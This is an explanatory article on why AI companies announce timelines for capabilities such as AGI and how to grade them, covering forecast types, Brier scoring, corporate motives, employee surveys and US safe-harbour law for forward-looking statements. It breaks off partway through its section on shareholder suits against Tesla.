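# Company AI timelines: why they are announced, and how projections for 2026 have turned out

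## What counts as an AI timeline, and what would make it checkable?

An AI timeline gives a date, or probabilities over dates, for a future capability of artificial intelligence (AI) or for the computing infrastructure behind it. AI companies often give timelines in interviews, livestreams, blog posts and investor calls, and independent forecasters publish them too. By April 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive within five years, as Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted in *AI 2027*, a story in dated episodes about how AI might develop. AGI means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, though definitions vary.

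Many timelines named 2026, and by December 2026 most of those dates have passed. Grading the timelines requires some care in identifying what each speaker committed to, because news coverage tends to treat different kinds of statements as the same.

### Five kinds of statement

A target is a date that an organisation says it is working towards, which need not be the date it thinks most likely. A forecast is a statement of what the speaker expects to happen, ideally with a probability. Guidance is a company's formal estimate to investors of its future revenue or spending. A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, often using the dates its author thinks most likely. A remark that something "could" happen by a date commits the speaker to almost nothing.

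Suppose an invented company is building an AI bookkeeper and mentions December 2027. The table gives the claim in each of the five forms.

| Kind | The claim | What follows if there is no AI bookkeeper by then |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "We are working to ship an AI bookkeeper by December 2027." | The project ran late, as its managers may have expected. |
| Forecast | "We see a 70% chance of an AI bookkeeper by December 2027." | The outcome was one to which the speaker gave 30%. |
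| Guidance | "We expect $400 million in revenue from our AI bookkeeper in 2027." | The estimate was wrong, and the accounts show by how much. |
| Scenario | "It is December 2027, and the AI bookkeeper is closing a small firm's accounts." | Events took another path. The author's odds may still have been sound. |
| "Could" | "AI could be doing your books by December 2027." | Nothing. The speaker never ruled this out. |

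Real statements can mix these forms. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, and that caveat marks the dates as targets. But he also said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would meet them, as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), which is closer to a forecast. The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* omitted the caveat and made a larger claim about ability, "full-blown AGI researchers by 2028". OpenAI has since described the March 2028 date more loosely. Its *Built for broad benefit*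 gives an "internal belief" that AI systems "may" by then be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff.

The word "could" needs care because speakers and listeners seem to attach it to different parts of the range. In *Verbal Probabilities*, Teigen, Juanchich and Filkukova described laptop batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours and asked which duration was "certain" and which was "possible". Speakers linked "certain" with low values and "possible" with high or maximal ones, which are unlikely. In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) reported that people nevertheless believe predictions of what "can" happen to be probable. The experiments concerned batteries, so applying the findings to dates is an inference. If they do apply, an executive who says that AI could do a job by 2027 may be naming the earliest date in a wide range while the audience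 takes it for the expected one.

A scenario can aim for predictive accuracy even if its full story is unlikely to happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues described theirs as "one of many possible futures" and also gave predictive accuracy as their goal. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland broadly accepted the interviewer's summary that many of the very concrete details were individually unlikely, but said that he and his co-authors had tried to write what they thought most likely on the most important points. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has only about an 11% chance of getting all ten right. It is therefore fair to grade a scenario on its main claims and general pace, but not to mark it down merely because the whole story did not happen.

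### What the date is attached to

Some timelines predict when AI will have a particular ability. AGI is the most loosely defined of these abilities. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems, is much narrower, and its score is usually the percentage of tasks a system gets right. A time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. For example, an AI with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

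Claims that AI will automate a job need their own definition of automation. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. No company has to make that choice, so anyone judging the claim would have to infer the answer. Still, the definition is much more specific than "AI that can program".

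Other timelines predict when an input, such as training compute, will reach a given level. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kokotajlo and colleagues put OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, nearly 70 times as much. The total depends on the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would reach roughly 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

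A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts of electrical power. It is used to measure data-centre size because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 2 kilowatts, one gigawatt runs 500,000 chips. Capital spending is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment, normally stated in dollars per year.

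The third thing people set dates for is effects, mainly revenue (what customers pay a company over a quarter or a year) and jobs, counted either as posts lost or as the share of work that AI has taken over. These depend on customers, managers and laws as well as on the technology. Inputs are the easiest to check, but a data centre opening on schedule does not show that the abilities its owner promised will follow. Heavy use of AI doesn't establish an effect either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour, but cautioned that the overall pace of research would probably not keep up with such figures.

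### What makes a claim gradable

A gradable claim has a defined event, a deadline, a stated probability, and a grader other than the speaker. Forecasting platforms, where strangers compete on accuracy and dispute the results, have the fullest rules for writing one. On Metaculus, a website where people assign probabilities to future events, every question needs resolution criteria, the rules fixed in advance that decide whether the forecast came true. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* say that question writers should define their terms, name an authoritative source of data and provide for edge cases. They also recommend a "clairvoyance test", under which someone who could see the future should be able to say definitively whether the event had happened. One of the site's examples of a question that does poorly on this test is whether an AI will show a goal that its human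 creators did not supply, since it is unclear how to define such a goal or tell it from other kinds.

Ordinary words can make a prediction as hard to check as abstract concepts can. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether Waymo, the robotaxi company, will "expand to London". That could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, which arrive months apart. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants that "regularly" sell food made from cultured animal products for under $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as regular, as selling or as a restaurant, and the bettors needed an arbiter. Careful drafting reduces such failures but doesn't eliminate them. Metaculus has historically had to annul about 8% of its questions, according to *Automating Forecasting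 Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026).

A checkable prediction needs a deadline, because without one it could always still come true later. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, closes with predictions for the next twelve months, each with a named event, a threshold and a deadline. The 2023 report predicted that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. A year later the report graded this a miss, although it says this has since happened. The grade was right because the prediction specified the year as well as the sum.

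The forecasters have graded 69 of their predictions since 2018, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a 48% success rate, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. They do the grading themselves and advise readers to treat the partial verdicts with suspicion. Their method also leaves out probabilities, so readers can't tell from the score whether the forecasters had thought a missed prediction unlikely or nearly certain.

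Metaculus does not let the author of a question decide its outcome, but companies usually judge whether they have met their own timelines, at least at first. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached its research-intern goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had met the goal by its own metrics.

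OpenAI's post also reports that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. That does not contradict a definition that includes human direction, but OpenAI chose the definition, took the measurements and judged the result itself. A stricter outside grader, using criteria fixed in October 2025, might have reached a different verdict.

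Reviewers using Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* also check whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the resolution criteria. The TechRadar headline about AGI researchers would have failed this check.

### The most likely year and the median

A forecaster who spreads probabilities over many years can summarise them by the mode or the median, which often give different dates. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. For a group of forecasters, the median is the middle answer.

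Suppose a forecaster gives an AI milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the remaining 43% on later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 30%, so the forecaster expects 2027 to end without the milestone. The cumulative chance first passes 50% in 2029. Forecasts about new technology are often lopsided in this way, because an event can come much later than expected but only a little earlier.

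*AI 2027* is the best-known case. In a note added in November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI at the time of publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the April 2025 medians for AGI as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when they began drafting in January 2024.

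By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved two to three years later, to the end of 2030. Newspapers reported a retreat, under headlines such as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The forecasters objected that several outlets had compared the old most likely year with new medians or with a model's output, which overstates the change. They conceded that they had not displayed the comparable numbers very prominently.

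### Scoring a probability

Once a forecast has a probability and the event has a clear outcome, anyone can score it. The usual measure is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 and a forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. If it does happen, the same forecasts score 0.04 and 0.49. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

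The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to state something other than what they believed. (His version adds up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, double the scale here.) To see why it works, let q be the probability that the forecaster really believes. The score that the forecaster should expect is then

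q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the stated probability, so the forecaster does best by stating p = q, which makes the first term zero. Overconfidence and excessive caution both worsen the score on average. Brier wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he states only 0% and 100% without the skill to justify it.

A forecast without a number has no single score, because the score depends on how the reader interprets the words. If one accepts OpenAI's verdict on its research intern, Altman's "plausible" gets a Brier score of 0.04 from a reader who takes it to mean 80% and 0.49 from one who takes it to mean 30%.

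Even when forecasts are numerical, one outcome cannot show whether a forecaster is good or bad. In the earlier example, the event did not happen, so the forecaster who said 30% looks far better than the one who said 80%. But if the true chance was 80%, the event would still not happen one time in five, and each time the worse forecaster would get the better score. Bosse and colleagues point out that a forecast is a probability but each event has only one outcome, so it takes many questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. A rough calculation suggests that it takes about a hundred independent questions to distinguish a ten-point difference from luck.

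Few executives have made close to a hundred dated predictions, and the ones they have made are not independent. A slow year for AI or a shortage of chips could make a dozen of them wrong at once, and those misses would be closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

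## Why do companies announce dates for AI?

AI companies seldom have to publish dates, and critics can check every date they do publish. But a date also reaches people whose decisions matter to the company. Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha (2007) described early announcements of ordinary products as strategic signals to customers, competitors, sales channels and investors. An AI company may also want to reach recruits, suppliers and lawmakers. The table lists six possible motives.

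| Who hears the date | What they may do differently | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Pay more for distant revenue and tolerate losses for longer | Capital |
| Customers | Wait for the promised product, or stay with the company that promised it | Sales that a rival would have made |
| Chipmakers, builders and utilities | Add capacity years before anyone uses it | Computing power when the company needs it |
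| Recruits | Join now rather than in five years | Scarce staff |
| The company's own employees | Drop work that doesn't serve the deadline | Focus |
| Lawmakers | Write rules sooner and ask the company for advice | Influence over the rules |

A company can have all six motives and still believe its dates.

### Raising capital

A nearer date makes the same future income worth more today. An investor who wants a 15% annual return would pay about $66 billion for $100 billion arriving in three years, but only about $25 billion if it arrives in ten. Moving the date seven years closer multiplies the price by almost 2.7.

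Executives present dates and spending plans together. When Altman announced the targets for an AI research intern and an AI researcher, OpenAI also outlined about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity at a cost of about $1.4 trillion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. A month earlier, he had told the newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if AI could not do things beyond human ability by 2030. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that prediction alongside his argument for more data centres, which was that OpenAI had models it could not release for lack of infrastructure. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) says such predictions help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into hardware and energy.

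None of this shows that investors respond to the date itself. *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals* (Prasad Mishra and Bhabra, 2001) tested this for ordinary products with an event study, which compares share prices when news comes out with the prices expected without it. Investors rewarded announcements that were hard to reverse and contained evidence, and they ignored bluffs. If AI investors behave the same way, announcing a date should raise a company's value when it comes with something like a signed construction contract, but not on its own.

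Investors are much worse at judging how good the promised product will be. Michigan State University's *Stock market fails to predict product performance* (2017) describes a study of early announcements for 208 vehicles in the US between 2001 and 2014. The market's reaction correctly predicted a vehicle's later performance only 48% to 55% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Investors can consult a long sales history for cars but not for AGI. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argued that promises matter most at this stage, when a technology has yet to prove useful and its developers must keep attracting investment.

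### Keeping customers from a rival

The classic economic account of early product announcements is Farrell and Saloner (1986), *Installed Base and Compatibility*. It analyses goods that become more valuable to each user as more people use compatible ones, such as a word processor whose files colleagues can open. The first people to switch to a better but incompatible product are at the greatest disadvantage, because few others can yet exchange files with them. Buyers may therefore stay with the old product for too long. If a company announces the new product early, some buyers wait for it, so the old product gains fewer users in the meantime and the new one has more buyers at launch, which can decide which product wins. Farrell and Saloner found that early announcements could raise or lower overall welfare.

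The announcements in their model are true, and buyers are right to believe them. Levy's essay *Vaporware* (1996) asked when a company would gain by lying. Vaporware is the industry's word for software that misses its announced date. In Levy's model, two firms sell equivalent products at cost. One of them will release an upgrade at date 3, 4 or 5, but buyers don't know which date. Each buyer is in the market for two periods, so those who expect an upgrade in the next period all buy from the upgrading firm to be in its network already. That firm can then charge 1 + β above cost, where β is the weight (between 0 and 1) that buyers give to the next period.

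A firm whose upgrade won't be ready until date 5 can collect this premium early by announcing it for date 3, if buyers believe the announcement. When date 3 passes without an upgrade, buyers revise their beliefs and the firm's next announcement is worth less. Levy compared the lie to "cashing in" on a reputation for honesty. Concern about such announcements also arose in *United States v. IBM*, where one of the central accusations was that IBM gained market power by announcing computers still early in development.

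Products are often late, so a missed date doesn't prove that a company lied. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) examined 123 important software products from 1985 to 1995 that companies had announced before release, and found that 47% arrived more than three months late. A 1995 survey of 8,000 American software projects by the Standish Group, a research firm, found that 84% missed their deadline, went over budget or lacked some planned features. With a failure rate that high, many companies must have missed dates they honestly expected to meet.

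False dates can also backfire, because a company's own customers may stop buying while they wait. *Vaporware: a tug of war between market freezing and cannibalisation* (2008) weighs this loss against the sales taken from rivals and concludes that misleading announcements are profitable only for firms with a small market share and a much better product on the way. By that reasoning, OpenAI, which has one of the world's most visited websites, should be wary of them. Subscriptions reduce the risk, though, because a ChatGPT subscriber usually gets the new model when it arrives, so a promised improvement is a reason to keep paying.

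The theory fits dates for the next model better than dates for AGI. A bank choosing a coding assistant can wait three months for a better one, but it can't reasonably postpone the purchase until AGI arrives. Many customers can also switch between companies' models fairly cheaply, which makes the network effect smaller than it was for 1980s software. An announced date could still discourage competitors. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* presents a model in which an established firm may falsely announce a product to keep a rival from developing the same one. In AI, the opposite reaction seems at least as likely, because a rival that believes AGI is two years away has a strong reason to speed up.

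### Getting suppliers to build, and dates that come true because people believe them

Chip factories and power plants take years to build, so suppliers have to expand before the demand exists. Altman has said that he ultimately wants OpenAI to add a gigawatt of computing capacity every week. At two kilowatts per chip, that would require 26 million chips a year. No manufacturer could supply that many without planning long in advance.

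A supplier that expands too early bears the loss, so it has good reason to demand contracts or deposits as well as a date. The announcement may have most of its effect before the contract is signed, by persuading a utility or chipmaker that the request is worth studying and that a supplier that declines will lose the business to competitors.

Sociologists have a general account of this process. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars founded in 2002, treats expectations as decisive in whether technologies succeed. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) surveys the field. Harro van Lente, who contributed to that survey, describes in his own work a cycle in which a promise becomes a requirement. Researchers promise a result to win support, and once their backers accept the promise, the researchers and everyone who has planned around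 them have to deliver it.

Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, projected that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he lengthened the period to about two years. Chip companies came to treat this projection as a timetable. Toolmakers developed the machines needed for the next generation of chips, designers planned products around chips that did not exist yet, and each manufacturer assumed its competitors would be on time. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps with the expected dates. Companies expected to fall behind their rivals if they missed the schedule, so they spent heavily to meet it, and that spending helped the projection come true.

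AI companies' dates for computing power could work in the same way, because enough money and coordination will usually get a data centre built. Dates for abilities are different, because belief can bring researchers and chips to a problem but can't make it easier. Moore's law also tracked a countable quantity over short intervals, so every participant could see whether the industry was on schedule, while "AGI by 2028" gives suppliers no intermediate step to aim for. Moore's law may also be unrepresentative, as it is famous for having held for so long. The Expectations Network warns that early hype about new fields is often "vastly disproportionate" to what follows.

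### Recruiting and focusing staff

A near date gives researchers reason to join the company now, because the decisive work will soon be over and the shares may soon be worth far more. For those worried about AI's dangers, it also means they have only a few years left to influence the outcome.

Companies compete for staff on grounds other than pay. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, encourages recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Amodei also worries that people are joining for the wrong reasons, and that interviewers now ask candidates a blunt question about money. Both reports suggest that a sense of mission matters in hiring, but neither shows that an announced date has ever brought anyone to the company.

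Focusing existing staff is a good reason to have a deadline, but that deadline could be private. Publishing it makes it harder to abandon quietly, which may motivate managers as much as researchers. Altman gave a different reason for publishing the research targets, saying that the possible effects were so large that openness was in the public interest. He promised to report both setbacks and progress.

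### Shaping regulation

Lawmakers who think powerful AI is two years away have little time to build their own expertise, so they may rely on the companies. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists among the company's goals that AI safety should be "a universal practice backstopped by law".

A company that asks for regulation can still serve its own interests if it gets the rules it prefers. In autumn 2026, an AI bill drafted by Anthropic leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the bill stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, a proposal in Congress. He did not think Anthropic's bill was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

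But alarming lawmakers is a risky way to sell a product. They may respond with delays, liability or a ban, and the companies have fought binding rules that came close to becoming law. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. If warnings about powerful AI were simply good for business, more technology companies would probably issue them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016. This contrast is only moderate evidence that the companies issuing warnings are sincere, because a young company needs attention more than Microsoft does.

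### Marketing or belief?

Critics think commercial motives explain most of what executives say. The German AI researcher Kristian Kersting told Barfield that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He thinks executives who call AI dangerous are also presenting themselves as the only people who can be trusted to run it. Marx (2026) argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that predictions of catastrophe win press coverage and impress investors. Barfield also cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published by early 2025, in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey shows that researchers and companies disagree, but not that either side is insincere.

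Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI's future at Cambridge, gave Barfield a simpler explanation: people who think current methods are very powerful are more likely to take jobs at companies betting on them. Some leaders also held dramatic views before they had a product to sell. In a February 2015 post, months before OpenAI's founding, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He gave no date, and his public tone became much more optimistic as OpenAI grew, so the post is weaker evidence of what he believes now.

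In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) wrote that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk might have selfish reasons for backing calls to slow AI down, but that dismissing the danger for that reason could be catastrophic.

The best public data on what people inside a company think come from Anthropic. In August 2026 it surveyed 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults (Zhou, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*), asking both groups largely the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 16, 2026) reports the results. Among the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

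*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. But 59% of Anthropic staff said that AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the US adults who use AI at work. When the researchers put each group's answers into an economic model, the median forecast for US growth in 2030 was 17.1% for the staff and 5.4% for the public.

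The survey suggests that Anthropic employees believe the near dates the company gives outsiders, since a single employee gains almost nothing by exaggerating in a questionnaire. It is much weaker evidence that the dates are right, because believers are more likely to apply, to accept an offer and perhaps to answer the survey. If Anthropic had drawn its staff from the general public, self-selection alone could explain the gap between respondents and the public only if believers were about 16 times as likely as doubters to end up as respondents. But Anthropic hires mostly from a much narrower group. If 70% of that group already held the belief, believers would need to be only a little over four times as likely.

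Most of the staff made that choice recently. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been at Anthropic for about nine months (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*, 2026). The staff may also have adopted one another's views, and many had money at stake. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a workforce that mixes true believers with people hoping to profit from the company's share offering. Anthropic began presenting that offering to investors on November 10, 25 days after it published the survey, according to its *Announcements* page.

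The same selection effect probably applies to company leaders. Someone who thought AGI was forty years away would have been less likely to found an AI company and would have had more trouble financing it. Executives can therefore believe their own forecasts and still be too optimistic as a group.

### What would tell them apart

Spending is good evidence that a company believes its date when the spending is hard to reverse and pays off only if the date is right. Much of the spending on data centres could pay off even if the date is wrong. Altman said in September 2025 that all the sites OpenAI was building would still not satisfy demand for ChatGPT. If so, the company would want them whether or not it expected superhuman AI by 2030. The $1.4 trillion figure was an outline of long-term plans, which is weaker evidence than a binding contract.

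Hiring data has similar problems as evidence. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions had become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring, and that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. A company that expected AI to take over junior technical work would behave this way. But Anthropic has also kept growing quickly, and the researchers identified human attention as the new bottleneck. The hiring data is consistent with a belief in rapid automation, but it doesn't show how soon the company expects AI to manage without people.

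Private forecasts would be better evidence of whether executives believe the dates they announce. If a company planned internally for a median AGI date of 2033 while its chief executive told investors 2028, that would be strong evidence of salesmanship. If the dates matched, the executive would probably be sincere. Forecasts by former employees who have sold their shares would also help, although people who leave may be unusually sceptical or worried.

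Bets can force people to define their claims. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) treats this as the same prediction delayed by two years, though the wording differs. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, offered Musk a million-dollar bet both times and got no reply. A million dollars is trivial to Musk, so his silence is weak evidence about his confidence. Agreed terms would have been more useful than the money, because they would have defined in advance what counted as a miss.

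### Why misses do not stop the announcements

The benefits of an announcement arrive at once, while the cost of a miss comes years later, if at all. Let G be the immediate gain, L the loss after a miss, p the probability of missing, r the annual discount rate and n the number of years until the deadline. Announcing pays if

G > pL / (1 + r)ⁿ

If a company has a 70% chance of missing a deadline three years away and a discount rate of 15% a year, staying silent is the better choice only if the loss from missing the deadline would be more than about 2.2 times the gain from announcing it. This leaves out legal penalties and any reluctance to mislead people.

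Missing a date for an ordinary product can substantially reduce a company's value. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 firms that missed deadlines for introducing products and found that news of the delay cut their market value by 5.25% on average, or about $119 million. Those firms had promised a particular product, so investors could see what was late and estimate the lost sales. When an executive's date for AGI passes, investors may have no agreed definition for judging whether it was missed, and no lost orders to count. The company has usually released better models in the meantime, and early investors may have made money even though the date was wrong.

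AI companies keep finding investors and recruits who did not act on the last announced date, though repeated misses should eventually destroy a company's credibility. These newcomers matter if customers can be fooled only once, as two earlier authors cited by Levy speculated. It can also be reasonable to keep listening after a miss. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in *Vaporware*, showed that announcements can convey some information about a product's quality even when they cost nothing to make. An investor can discount the year in an executive's forecast and still take the forecast as a sign that the company expects its next models to be much better.

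## Are public companies held to their forecasts more strictly than private ones?

A listed company has many more shareholders who can sue over a failed forecast, but US law gives it a defence that private companies lack. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements, the legal term for a company's statements about its future. If a forecast meets the law's conditions, shareholders can't win damages when it turns out wrong. The law firm Venable's guide *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) describes the aim as encouraging companies to share projections in good faith without fear of unlimited liability.

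### How the safe harbour works

The safe harbour in the U.S. Code covers projections of revenue, profit or capital spending, management's plans for its operations and products, and the assumptions behind them. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 would probably count as a plan if OpenAI were listed. A prediction that AI will surpass humans by some year is less clearly covered, because it is about AI in general rather than the company. A lawyer could still argue that it is an assumption behind the company's spending.

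A company can defend a forecast by showing that it labelled the statement as forward-looking and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. Even without those warnings, it wins unless the shareholders prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading. An executive who honestly expects AGI in two years therefore faces little legal risk from shareholders if it takes twenty, even if the belief was foolish. Because the statute joins the two defences with "or", its wording also protects a forecast that the speaker disbelieved, provided it was labelled and carried those warnings.

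Courts have disagreed about how good the warnings must be. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), a federal appeals court let shareholders seek internal documents to find out whether a company's warnings were adequate. Some lawyers expected companies to forecast less as a result, but the law firm Paul, Weiss concluded in a later article that fears for the safe harbour had not come true.

A speaker can protect a spoken forecast by saying that it is forward-looking, that results might differ materially, and where listeners can find a written list of the risks, which is why calls with investors open with a legal announcement. An executive who skips these warnings on a podcast loses their protection, but shareholders still have to prove that he knew the forecast was false. The safe harbour also creates no duty to update a forecast, so a speaker can leave an old date uncorrected after he has stopped believing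 it.

It is difficult for shareholders to prove what an executive knew. The best evidence would often be the company's internal forecasts, but the 1995 Act generally stops shareholders from demanding documents until their suit has survived a motion to dismiss. To get that far, they usually need other signs that the executive knew better.

### Where the protection stops

The safe harbour excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. It also excludes companies that do not yet file regular public reports, and those that a court or regulator has found in breach of the anti-fraud rules within the past three years. Shareholders who buy in an IPO can sue the company over a materially false registration statement without proving intent to deceive. A company's forecasts therefore carry the most legal risk during its IPO,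 and less once it has listed. Even during an IPO, a company can rely on an older doctrine under which courts may dismiss a suit over a forecast that came with adequate warnings.

Private companies have no such statutory protection, and the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, applies to the sale of any security, whether or not it is listed. Theranos, a private blood-testing company, told investors that it would make more than $100 million in revenue in 2014, but it made little more than $100,000. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, charged the company and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, with fraud over this and other claims.

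In practice, a private company's forecasts probably get less scrutiny. Only people who bought or sold its securities can sue under Rule 10b-5, and there are few of them. They have no daily share price to show how much a false statement cost them, and investors who hope to profit from a public listing have reason to avoid a public dispute with the founder.

### Vague promises and casual channels

Some statements are too vague to sue over. Lawyers call them puffery, meaning praise or optimism so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In September 2026 Altman said that the future could be "more like a Renaissance than an industrial revolution" (Constantin, 2026, *'We now have an AI research intern'*), but no court could decide whether that had happened. The forecast "We will have an automated AI researcher by March 2028" is much more specific, though a court would still need a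 definition of a researcher.

Opinions also get some protection under *Omnicare* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it proves wrong. Speakers can still be liable for opinions they do not hold, or for opinions that mislead investors by leaving out facts about their basis.

The SEC's anti-fraud rules also cover false statements made through informal channels. SEC guidance from 2008 applies them to company websites, and in 2018 Musk and his electric-car company Tesla each paid $20 million to settle SEC charges over his tweet that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. When Musk's rocket company SpaceX launched a website for its IPO, it filed material about the offering with the SEC as its *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), a type of document companies may use alongside the formal prospectus.

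The channel a company uses affects how precise its statement is and what warnings come with it. The last column below is an inference from the rules, not a count of lawsuits.

| Channel | Protection for a forecast | Chance that a court or regulator tests it |
|---|---|---|
| IPO prospectus | No statutory safe harbour | High: SEC staff review it before the sale, and buyers need not prove intent |
| Earnings forecast by a listed company | Full, with the usual warnings | Fairly high: the accounts show the miss, and the share price may fall |
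| Later stock-market filing | Full, except inside the audited accounts | Moderate: the wording is precise, but so are the warnings |
| Blog post by a listed company | Full only if warnings accompany it | Low, unless it contains a false claim about the present |
| Podcast remark by its chief executive | Usually only the need to prove knowledge | Very low for AGI dates, which courts may treat as opinion |

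A private company has no safe harbour for forecasts in its blog posts or podcast remarks, but those forecasts become a legal risk mainly when investors rely on them to buy its shares.

### The Tesla suits

Two groups of shareholders sued Tesla over dated promises, and both lost before trial. The earlier suit concerned Tesla's statements in 2017 that it was on track to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of that year. It missed that target. A trial judge dismissed the case, and the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the dismissal in January 2021, as Shearman & Sterling's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of A Putative Securities Class Action* reported. The appeals court treated the production goal as a protected plan and held that saying a company is "on track" merely repeats the goal. That gives companies considerable freedom, since investors may well hear "on track"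 as a report on current progress.

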